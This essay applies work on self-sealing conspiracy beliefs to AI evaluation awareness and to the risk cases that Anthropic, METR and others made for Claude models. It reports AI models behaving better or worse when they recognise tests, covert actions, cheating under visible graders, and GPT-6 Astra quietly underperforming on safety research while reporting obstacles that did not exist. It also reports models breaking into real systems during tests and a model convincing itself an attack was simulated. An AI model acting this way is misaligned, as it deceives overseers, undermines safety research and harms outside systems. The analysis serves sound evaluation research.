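Philosophers have studied self-sealing beliefs mainly in connection with conspiracy theories. People who hold such beliefs count even contrary evidence as support. In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, Brian Keeley (1999) argues that explaining away contrary evidence is not always a mistake. Conspirators, unlike the natural phenomena physicists study, try to mislead investigators, so a true theory about a conspiracy should predict some misleading evidence.

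Keeley objects that if an investigation keeps failing to find positive evidence, the believer has to suppose that more and more people are lying or have been fooled. Eventually the believer must distrust so many people and institutions that they have little reason to trust anyone about anything. Keeley does not say exactly when this becomes unreasonable. His argument is stronger where institutions are independent of each other. In the Soviet Union, one party controlled the newspapers, the courts and the health ministry, so a citizen who doubted all of them about Sverdlovsk had to assume only that the party was lying.

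M. Giulia Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, looks instead at how a person holds the belief. Two exiles might both have believed in 1925 that the Trust was a police operation. One would have changed his mind if the Trust had carried out attacks that seriously damaged the Soviet government, while the other would have treated any such attack as part of the deception. Both are right, but only the second exile's belief is self-insulated in Napolitano's sense, meaning that no contrary evidence can weaken it. She accepts that someone who believes in a conspiracy should expect some misleading evidence, but argues that this cannot justify resisting all contrary evidence.

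Conservation of expected evidence supports her conclusion, because the second exile cannot consistently give weight to evidence on only one side. In practice it is hard to tell whether someone's belief is self-insulated, because few people say in advance what would change their minds, and some who do will find a reason not to change them when that evidence appears.

### How reasonable people can draw opposite conclusions

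Two people can react to the same report in opposite ways without either holding a belief that nothing could disprove. In *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014), the psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp worked out when probability theory allows this. If two people agree on how likely the report would be if a hypothesis were true and if it were false, the report must shift their beliefs in the same direction. Their beliefs can shift in opposite directions if they disagree about some other fact that affects what the report means.

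For an inspection, that further fact could be how many of the unsound sites are concealers. Suppose a trusting evaluator thinks a site is 60% likely to be sound, 35% likely to be a crude violator and 5% likely to be a concealer. A wary evaluator puts these probabilities at 40%, 10% and 50%. They agree on how often each type of site produces each kind of report. Sound sites usually have some minor faults, while concealers tidy theirs away.

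| Inspection report | Sound site | Crude violator | Concealer | Trusting evaluator's new estimate that the site is sound | Wary evaluator's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 30% | 5% | 90% | 74% (from 60%) | 21% (from 40%) |
| Minor faults | 70% | 15% | 8% | 88% | 84% |
| Serious violations | 0% | 80% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

A report of no faults leaves each evaluator more convinced of their original opinion. The trusting evaluator mainly takes it to rule out crude violators, while the wary one mainly takes it as a sign that someone prepared the site. But a report of minor faults would have brought them almost into agreement, so the wary evaluator's suspicion is open to evidence. Rossel's remark about food that was unavailable in Prague fits this pattern, since an ordinary wartime town would have had shortages.

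Jern and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people tended to change their beliefs in the directions the researchers' analysis predicted. This does not justify every case of polarisation. The wary evaluator still needs a reason to think that half of all such sites are concealers, because otherwise the disagreement about the site just becomes a disagreement about an unchecked assumption.

### Four tests of a suspicion

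An evaluator can start by asking whether any result would count against the suspicion. The Soviet officers in 1991 do badly on this test, because they took empty laboratories as a sign of good concealment and would have taken active ones as a sign of weapons work. Someone who suspected that Theresienstadt was staged does better, because free access and private conversations with randomly chosen prisoners could have counted against the suspicion.

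This test can wrongly reject a true suspicion when the evaluator has no way to obtain a reassuring result. In the 1970s, a Western analyst who suspected the Soviet Union could say that open inspections would be reassuring, but the treaty did not provide for any. The test is also easy to pass dishonestly. A Soviet official could have promised to believe Nixon on a condition that would never be met, such as inspectors searching every university and company laboratory in the United States.

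It also matters whether the evaluator proposed concealment before the good news arrived. Golitsyn, Angleton's adviser, first told the CIA that the split between the Soviet Union and China was real. According to Royden, one of his questioners then wondered aloud whether it might be a deception, and Golitsyn soon adopted that view. His claims about traitors changed in the same way. Early on, he said the KGB had no agent in the CIA as senior as the head of a country desk, but in 1964 he said there could be 30 agents.

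An early prediction can still be wrong. Golitsyn's warning about false defectors came before Nosenko's defection and seemed to fit him, but it was so broad that it would have fitted almost any new defector. A suspicion that arises late can also be right, as at Sverdlovsk, where it followed the deaths. An evaluator who thinks of concealment only after seeing the evidence should look for new evidence, because the evidence that suggested the idea cannot independently test it.

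A suspicion becomes less credible if it has to assume ever more skill or wider collusion to survive, which is Keeley's main concern. Angleton's theory began with a few false agents. To explain how the KGB could manage them all, believers in the theory added a secret unit separate from the KGB's known departments. Golitsyn told the CIA that the invasion of Hungary in 1956 and the Cuban missile crisis had also been deceptions. Angleton believed that the quarrels between Moscow and several other communist governments were staged, which would have required states with strong reasons to oppose each other to cooperate.

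The number of people a deception would require is a poor guide, by itself, to whether suspicion is warranted. About 100 officers kept the WiN deception going, and tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet weapons programme. Most of those workers did not need to know the whole plan, and the state could punish anyone who talked. It matters more why a theory of concealment grows. Western estimates of the Soviet programme grew because defectors described more of it, while Angleton's believers expanded his theory to explain away sources who contradicted it.

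The most useful test is whether the suspicion makes a checkable prediction that would probably be false if the subject were sound. The Soviet Union blamed the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat, which would have made people ill wherever they bought it, mostly with intestinal anthrax. A leak from the military plant would have infected the lungs of people downwind. Matthew Meselson, Jeanne Guillemin and colleagues reported in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the plant, in line with the wind on a single day, and that livestock had died further along the same line. Meselson had earlier found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the evidence changed his mind.

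A successful prediction supports a theory only if it comes from that theory. Only one of Golitsyn's five CIA suspects was a real agent. Golitsyn knew about that agent from his own work in the KGB, but he had inferred the other four from his theory and from CIA files. The correct name was therefore evidence that he had been a real KGB officer, but almost no evidence of a master plot.

Checking a prediction can also take longer than an evaluator can wait. Meselson's team could not begin work in Sverdlovsk until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. For the 13 years before that, governments had to decide how far to trust Soviet assurances without the map of victims that later discredited the claim that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak.

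## Do AI systems behave differently when they recognise a test?

If an AI model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, it must be able to tell tests from real use, and its behaviour must improve when it thinks it is being tested. Evaluators can check both predictions within weeks. Since 2025, researchers have measured both, as well as how often models say they are being tested. Newer models recognise tests more often, but the effect on their behaviour varies, and in several experiments recognising a test made their behaviour worse.

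### Telling a test from real use

The most direct way to find out whether a model recognises a test is to ask it. Li and colleagues did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real chats and programming sessions. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange came from a test suite or from ordinary use. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

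The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. All three companies have since released stronger models, so today's figures are probably higher.

Smaller models are worse at recognising tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 publicly downloadable models, and 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714 on a set of chat transcripts, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Size mattered less than training to follow instructions. A tenfold increase in size added about 0.07 to the score, while the training added between 0.05 and 0.17.

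A model that distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.89 would make many mistakes, but it could still conceal misbehaviour if it were cautious. Suppose the strength of the signs of a test follows one bell curve for tests and another of the same width for real use. A model that acted on its best guess would mistake about 19% of tests for real use and misbehave in them, so it would have only a 1 or 2% chance of passing 20 independent tests. If it instead misbehaved only when the signs of real use were very strong, it could limit its mistakes to 1% of tests and still recognise about 28% of real use. It would then have an 82% chance of passing all 20.

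A model working on a task may recognise tests less often than these figures suggest, because nobody has asked it to look for signs of one. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself. This assumes the model answers honestly. A model could hide its ability to recognise tests by deliberately giving wrong answers, and neither Li and colleagues nor earlier researchers have checked for this.

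Models' apparent ability to recognise tests also depends partly on format and writing style. Nayan and colleagues used a set of 5,733 prompts that separates the purpose of a request from its format, so that some real requests look like exam questions and some test questions look like casual messages. The best score fell to 0.622. Two models that had done fairly well on the chat transcripts dropped to about chance, because they called almost everything in exam format a test. Li and colleagues found that all the models they compared rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. A study that takes its real conversations from one model and its tests from another will therefore partly measure the difference between the two models' writing styles.

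Whether a model identifies a transcript as a test also depends on what it is asked. Li and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 transcripts from two tests built around realistic professional work. When they asked about the motive for the exchange, it almost never said that someone was measuring performance. When they asked where the same transcripts came from, it attributed them to a test suite more than 89% of the time. Both answers are reasonable, since a realistic test contains a practical task.

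When asked, one model identified standard safety tests as tests 98.9 to 100% of the time, according to *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, an article in The Decoder about OpenAI's work on simulating real use before a release. Such a figure can mislead without the rate at which the model mistakes real use for a test, because a model that called everything a test would also score 100%.

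### Saying so

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for signs that six open models recognised a test, both in their internal activity and in their answers. The researchers built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to either a real user or an evaluator. At the best point in each model, the probe separated ordinary chats from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7. The researchers also collected three answers from each model to each of 1,000 questions from an honesty test. Depending on the model, between 93.9% and 99.8% of the answers contained no sign that the model suspected a test.

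The models seldom mentioned tests on the questions that the probe scored as most test-like. The correlation between probe scores and these mentions was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no stronger than for a probe pointing in a random direction. However, when Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the internal signal in some of the models, those models talked about tests more. The signal can therefore influence what a model writes, but an evaluator who counts mentions of tests will miss most of it.

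Larger models remark on tests more often, and the rate can also rise during training. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 20% to 80%, according to Li and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's figures. OpenAI found a similar trend in its model o3 during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful results. The training was meant to improve o3's capabilities, but the model also began to reason more about how its work would be graded or overseen, which OpenAI calls metagaming. Metagaming increased in games and tests of skill as well as in safety tests, so a model can learn to think about graders without being trained on safety tests.

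OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a separate term, oversight gaming, for cases where the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean.

Counting how often models mention being tested becomes less useful if they write down less of their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, mentioned tests much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it writes down less. Transformer notes that its true rate of recognising tests may therefore be higher still. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed even more signs of awareness, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to Kumari, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can measure. Apollo withheld a verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 because the model mentioned being tested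 so often.

### When recognition improves behaviour

The best evidence that awareness of being tested can produce good results comes from experiments that changed models' awareness while keeping the test the same. OpenAI and Apollo ran one in 2025 as part of a study of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to read a set of rules against scheming and reason about them before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

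The same training also made the models more likely to write that they were probably being tested. To see whether this affected behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested and less common when they added them. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests. The experiment does not show how much, and the models may also have learned to follow the rules. OpenAI warned that awareness of being tested might be distorting the results.

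In 2025, Anthropic researchers identified features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were active when a scenario seemed fake or suspicious, and suppressed them during safety tests. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Anthropic concluded that the model's awareness of being tested explained part, but not all, of its improvement over earlier models. Li and colleagues list this among several studies in which altering such features changed how safely a model behaved.

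These interventions are hard to interpret because a feature may affect more than one ability. A model that can't recognise a suspicious situation may also be worse at recognising a harmful request, and would then misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests. Similar experiments on o3 gave mixed results. On some tests, misaligned actions disappeared whether the researchers pushed the model towards thinking it was in a test or away from it. If awareness of being tested were simply suppressing misaligned actions, pushing the model away from that awareness should have increased them.

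### When recognition makes behaviour worse

Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a study on 3 November 2026 in which OpenAI's models respected warnings less often in a test than in real use. They took the real cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points across the six models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

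In 57.0 to 83.7% of test attempts, and in 4.6 to 23.5% of real cases, the models wrote that they were being evaluated. But how well they did depended more on what they thought the test was for than on whether they noticed it. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection. A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in material that the model reads, so a model looking out for one has a reason to ignore a warning that someone seems to have planted.

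This explanation is plausible but not proven. The researchers did not assign the guesses at random, and the scenarios that led models to guess wrong may have been harder. Hsu and Arnesen also say that the test matches the real cases only approximately. Even so, only a very poor match could hide a large effect in the opposite direction in all six models.

OpenAI found that the test scores still helped to rank the models. However, the gap varied by 27 points from one model to another, so two models with similar test scores could behave quite differently in real use, where a small lead in the test could be reversed.

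Nayan and colleagues found further evidence that the wording of a test affects models' behaviour more than whether it sounds like a test. They gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests and had another AI model judge the answers. On average, the models complied 18.0% of the time. When they were told that a grader would assess the response, compliance fell to 13.2%, as one would expect if models behave better when they think they are being tested. But when they were told that the situation was real, compliance fell further, to 12.2%. Calling the situation hypothetical had little effect on most models, although it raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one. If the models were only hiding their willingness to comply from graders, they should not have become more careful when told that the situation was real.

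These statements told the models what to believe, so the results show how a model reacts to a claim about its situation. A model that has worked out for itself that it is in a test may react differently. The results also depended on the scoring method. When an AI judge scored the answers, 21 of 140 comparisons showed a statistically significant effect, but only one did with a simpler keyword search.

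Training can also teach a model to behave badly when it sees a grader. In August 2026 Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks it could find, many of them faulty or impossible to complete honestly. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model cheated freely on graded tasks but was no worse than the normal version on safety tests that didn't involve hacking or grading. The model refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example, and would not try to escape onto the internet. Yet Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

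Hacker Opus is an extreme case that Anthropic created deliberately, but the mechanism is ordinary. A model that has earned rewards by giving graders what they seem to want may do the same in a safety test. If it treats the test as a contest, it will cheat to win, and if the scenario seems to call for a villain, it may act as one. Research presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, explains some apparent scheming as an attempt to please researchers and calls it performative misalignment.

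A model may scheme because it thinks researchers want to see scheming. This explanation can be tested, although it could easily be used to excuse every failure. If it is right, the model should scheme less when it has reason to think that researchers want honesty, or that nobody is watching. A model that schemes for its own ends should instead scheme more when it thinks it is unobserved.

### Astra's unfinished work

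Models can also hold back in ordinary work, where nobody is testing them. In August 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra was performing oddly on safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. One project, an evaluation of whether models commit sabotage, made no progress for days until the researchers switched to another model. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report of 4 November at length.

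OpenAI tested models on pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. The names, comments and documentation presented one task in each pair as safety research and the other as capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well on both versions.

The researchers then removed groups of runs to see where the gap came from. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, gives the results.

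| Runs included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs where Astra wrote that it would withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs where it expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

Most of the gap therefore came from runs in which Astra briefly expressed an ethical doubt but neither refused nor wrote down a decision to do less. The doubts may not have caused the poor work, since they may have been more common on the harder tasks. But the gap grew by half when OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, which also points to excessive caution.

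OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research or hide its abilities in order to influence decisions about its release, though it could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down. Many of the tasks would be alarming in another setting, such as training a model to evade its monitors. Marcus Williams of OpenAI suggested that Astra found such tasks dubious but did not want to refuse them openly. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied to a similar defence that an aligned model would have told the user that it did not want to help.

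The gap was almost zero at the start of Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points by the end. In certain tests, one of the automated graders in that training rated covert underperformance more favourably than an open refusal or a complete job. OpenAI could not establish that this grader was the cause.

The monitors that OpenAI uses to detect misaligned behaviour mostly missed the problem. In employees' everyday use of Codex, Astra wrote down a decision to withhold help without telling the user in only 0.25% of requests for safety research, compared with 0.11% for capabilities research. The experiment suggests the true rates are higher, because most of the shortfall in the experiment occurred without such a statement. OpenAI's system card had reported in September that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000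 internal tasks. That comparison may be accurate for the behaviour it measured, but it leaves out any misbehaviour the monitors didn't flag.

The system card also reports that Astra could escape detection when researchers told it to underperform in a test. The later finding shows that it sometimes underperforms without instructions. Neither finding shows that Astra underperforms to deceive evaluators about what it can do. But if researchers use such a model to build or run safety tests, its poor work could make the results misleading even if the model being tested conceals nothing. The tested model could appear to lack a dangerous capability, or the test could seem to fail for technical reasons.

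### Good results and bad results

Recognising a test can make either passes or failures less reliable, depending on which models it affects. Suppose the 100 subjects in the original test, half of them sound, are AI models that learn to recognise it. A pass becomes less reliable if many of the unsound models respond by behaving well, and a failure does if many of the sound models misunderstand what the test is for and fail it.

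| | Nobody recognises the test | Unsound models hide | Sound models misread the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound models that pass | 48 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Unsound models that pass | 5 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Chance that a model that passes is sound | 91% | 62% | 86% |
| Chance that a model that fails is unsound | 96% | 91% | 69% |

If unsound models hide their faults during a test, a pass loses most of its value as evidence, but a failure is still strong evidence that a model is unsound. The experiments on o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that something like this happened to some extent in 2025. The OpenAI study of warnings is closer to a second case, in which sound models fail because they misread the test. A failure then means much less, though a pass is still fairly strong evidence that a model is sound. If both happened at once, 30 of the 50 sound models and 30 of the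 50 unsound models would pass, so the result would not help the evaluator tell them apart.

An evaluator who knows only that a model often mentions tests can't tell which of these cases applies. It would be wrong to discount every pass from such a model while accepting every failure, because awareness of the test might have produced either. It is more useful to know what the model thinks the test is for, which its written reasoning sometimes shows. A pass deserves less weight if the model worked out what the evaluator wanted to see, and a failure deserves less if the model thought the test was measuring something else.

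A failure that comes from misreading a test can still be a warning about real use, because models also mistake real use for tests. In the OpenAI study, judging by their own remarks, models made this mistake in up to 23.5% of real cases. A test can also have real consequences when the model correctly recognises it as a test. In 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to get information about the evaluation.

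## What have AI evaluators concluded from clean results they did not trust?

Four organisations had to interpret clean results they distrusted for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Apollo Research declined to reach a conclusion, and the UK AI Security Institute reported a clean result with warnings. Anthropic combined the clean results with other evidence to argue that the risk was very low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk was very low but doubted part of Anthropic's argument.

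### Two outside tests of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January. In preliminary tests it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it was being tested. Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes a statement, which Apollo helped to write, that Apollo's testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

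In effect, Apollo gave the pass a likelihood ratio of 1. The true ratio was probably a little higher, because some badly misaligned models would misbehave even in a test they recognised, and Apollo saw no such misbehaviour. But Apollo did not count the pass against the model, and it thought better experiments could produce real evidence, so its suspicion could still be tested. Apollo was limited by lack of time as well as by the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic had published the system card by 6 February, less than two weeks after Apollo received the first version of the model.

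The UK AI Security Institute spent three working days testing the model. It placed the model in a simulated research job at an AI company, where the model could have sabotaged safety research, and the institute found no sabotage. The model refused 26% of the safety research tasks, compared with about 60% for two earlier Claude models, so the institute probably had more finished work to examine.

The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of these interactions, but this was weak evidence that it had not noticed. When the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time. The low rate of mentions therefore gives little reason to trust the institute's clean result more than Apollo's. The institute warned that awareness of being tested might have affected the results, and that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely or wait until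 it was confident of escaping detection.

### Anthropic's case for very low risk

On 10 February Anthropic published a longer argument about whether the model might sabotage the work of the organisations using it. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* concentrates on "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful goals that a model would pursue across many situations and try to hide. Anthropic makes three main claims about them:

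- Models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have such goals.
- Its assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of them.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment.

Anthropic says that none of these claims is sufficient alone, but that together they make such goals very unlikely. The prior comes from the claim about training, the favourable result from the assessment, and the detection rate from the claim about hiding. The table combines the three, using illustrative numbers and assuming that a model without dangerous goals always passes.

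| Share of models with dangerous goals that the assessment would catch | Chance of dangerous goals after a pass, if it was 5% before | Chance after a pass, if it was 30% before |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 18% |
| 0% | 5% | 30% |

If the assessment catches nothing, the conclusion depends entirely on the claim about training.

Anthropic supports the claim about training partly with its experience of earlier models. Many people had used Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes for important work, and Anthropic thinks it would probably have seen warning signs if that model had been pursuing harmful goals. It considers Opus 4.6 similar enough for the same reasoning to apply. But the good record of Opus 4.5 is also a favourable result, so it is open to some of the same doubt. A chain of such comparisons could also miss a gradual change, because small differences between successive models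 can add up. Anthropic says the argument would not work for every future model, since it needs a recent predecessor that had similar training and is not much less capable.

Its other evidence about training depends less on trusting a model's good behaviour. Anthropic's researchers had tried to produce misaligned models, but small changes to the normal training did not readily produce models with consistent or subtle harmful goals. One model misbehaved only in some settings. Models trained to lie about certain subjects usually admitted it when pressed. These experiments used weaker models than Opus 4.6, but they suggest that a carefully hidden goal is unlikely to arise by accident.

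Anthropic cites Opus 4.6's mistakes as evidence that the model could not hide such goals. Opus 4.6 sometimes got dates wrong or accidentally deleted files, even in programming work that its training had heavily optimised. Anthropic argues that a model this unreliable would probably have revealed such goals at some point in the many tests and monitored conversations. It also cites audits in which investigators using its methods found most of the faults that researchers had planted in other models.

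Researchers told Opus 4.6 to complete a secret side task while a monitor watched, and the model succeeded only 18% of the time. But a model that was good at deception might sandbag, or deliberately score low, and Anthropic accepts that this is harder to rule out on such tests than on programming tasks. Anthropic had no confidence in the results of a second test of this kind because it had not got the model to perform at its best.

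Besides relying on the absence of bad goals, Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 could not carry out long, complicated plans under the company's security and monitoring without someone noticing. This would limit the harm from a misaligned model, but this argument too depends on how well the company can measure hidden abilities.

### METR's disagreement

METR examined an unredacted version of Anthropic's argument and asked the company more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It also accepts the claim about training and agrees that the assessment found no evidence of dangerous goals, but its verdict on whether the model could have hidden such goals is "Uncertain".

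METR mainly objected that the assessment might not be sensitive enough. It expected models to recognise many of the scenarios as artificial, and it wanted to know how often this happened and how it changed their behaviour. Anthropic had run most of its important tests both with and without suppressing the model's internal signs of this awareness, but METR still found the analysis too shallow.

METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and 5 in which Opus 4.5 did, though it had not looked for cheating in exactly the same way for both models. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than secretly planning a catastrophe, but an assessment that misses minor faults may miss serious ones too, especially if the model tries to hide them.

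METR was also less willing to trust Opus 4.6 on the basis of Opus 4.5's good behaviour. Anthropic had told it privately about changes in scale and training, and METR thought the two models might differ too much for that behaviour to provide strong assurance. METR classed this as a minor issue, but if the assessment is unreliable, the case for trusting Opus 4.6 has to rely most on the evidence from Opus 4.5.

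METR (2026) says that it would have been less confident without a piece of evidence from outside the original argument, which was that the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capabilities. Real use avoids the problem of artificial scenarios, but problems only count as evidence if somebody notices them. For outside customers, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage and relied on users and researchers to report problems. The lack of reports was therefore fairly good evidence against open disasters, but much weaker evidence against subtle sabotage.

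Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but the only change it required was a vaguer description of one minor issue. METR wants to end the general veto in future. The two organisations also worked together on a pilot report in 2025, with a similar outcome. According to Anthropic, METR and an internal Anthropic team both endorsed the assessed level of risk but doubted some of the argument and evidence.

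### The incidents that nobody noticed

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview still rated the risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models. Events that summer showed that a lot can go wrong without anyone noticing.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own test records, according to a letter from the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026). Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a wrongly configured test environment had let the models reach the internet. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as the tests required.

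Anthropic (2026) used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed another set in which models also had internet access. The company found that set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

This incident happened before the model's public release, so it does not contradict METR's statement about the weeks after it. But the incident had been in Anthropic's records for more than a month when METR completed its review, and neither organisation knew about it. They were relying on the fact that no incidents were known, which is weaker evidence than knowing that none had occurred.

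The models escaped notice without needing to be good at concealment. According to the letter, Mythos 5 had correctly worked out that its planned action would be a real attack if its environment were real, and then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic could read this in the model's reasoning once it looked. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

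In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, a change it first made in its August risk report. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents, not to the discovery of hidden goals. This is reasonable, because the same clean results justify less confidence once an evaluator learns that its detection rate is lower than it thought.

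The August report also makes its dependence on detection more explicit. Its first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", broadly the ability to reason or act against the company's oversight without leaving signs. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic accepts that several of its other claims would fail if this one were false. He thinks the claim is probably true for now and agrees with the overall rating, but he objects that much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might have recognised as tests.

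He also disputes Anthropic's view that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines its assessments, arguing that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. If researchers suppress this awareness in an ordinary model and its behaviour gets only slightly worse, they have learned how awareness affects a model that may have little to hide. A model with a harmful plan would have a much stronger reason to behave differently in a test.

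Kumari reports that Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but also wants to rely on them less. It wants separate arguments that would hold even if models recognised every test, based on evidence such as monitoring of real use. The incidents suggest that this monitoring needs testing too. When a company searches its records and finds no problems, it can count that as evidence only if it knows how often its searches find problems that are there.

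### Mythos 5.2 and the missing number

Anthropic rated the risk as low again in November, when it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The company acknowledges that the models often suspect they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. It says it also draws on monitoring during training, internal transcripts, outside testing and study of the models' internal activity. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release, according to Help Net Security.

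The claim about covert capabilities had become harder to defend. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, quotes the system card as finding that Mythos 5.2 hid its actions better than earlier Claude models in several tests, particularly when monitors could not see its reasoning. Anthropic still considered the model's scores low enough to support arguments that rely on detecting harmful actions. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low.

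Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated safety audits and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had influenced its behaviour, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company says almost nothing about the direction or size of that influence. Without that information, readers of the system card cannot tell whether to discount the clean results or the bad ones.

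An outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating, then added one sentence telling the model that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. On this task, an evaluator who saw only the version with the added sentence would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. However, the sentence was an unusually obvious clue, and the result from one task cannot be used to correct the results from all others.

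### Could any result refute the suspicion?

Some critics think that AI safety researchers across the field treat bad behaviour as confirmation of their fears and explain good behaviour away. Christopher Summerfield of the UK AI Security Institute and colleagues made a related criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers were too quick to see human abilities in their animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in studies of scheming and ask for clear hypotheses and proper control conditions.

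Some critics of scheming research worry mainly that researchers read too much into failures, but their criticism also applies to passes. If researchers never state what a scheming model would do differently from a sound one, neither a failure nor a pass can show whether the model is scheming. A control condition helps in both cases. For example, if a model behaves just as badly when it has nothing to gain, its behaviour is poor evidence of a strategy.

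*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) argues more broadly that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on parables and analogies and does not offer a theory that data could refute. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. The paper is by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. They have a commercial interest in continued AI development, but that does not make their objection wrong.

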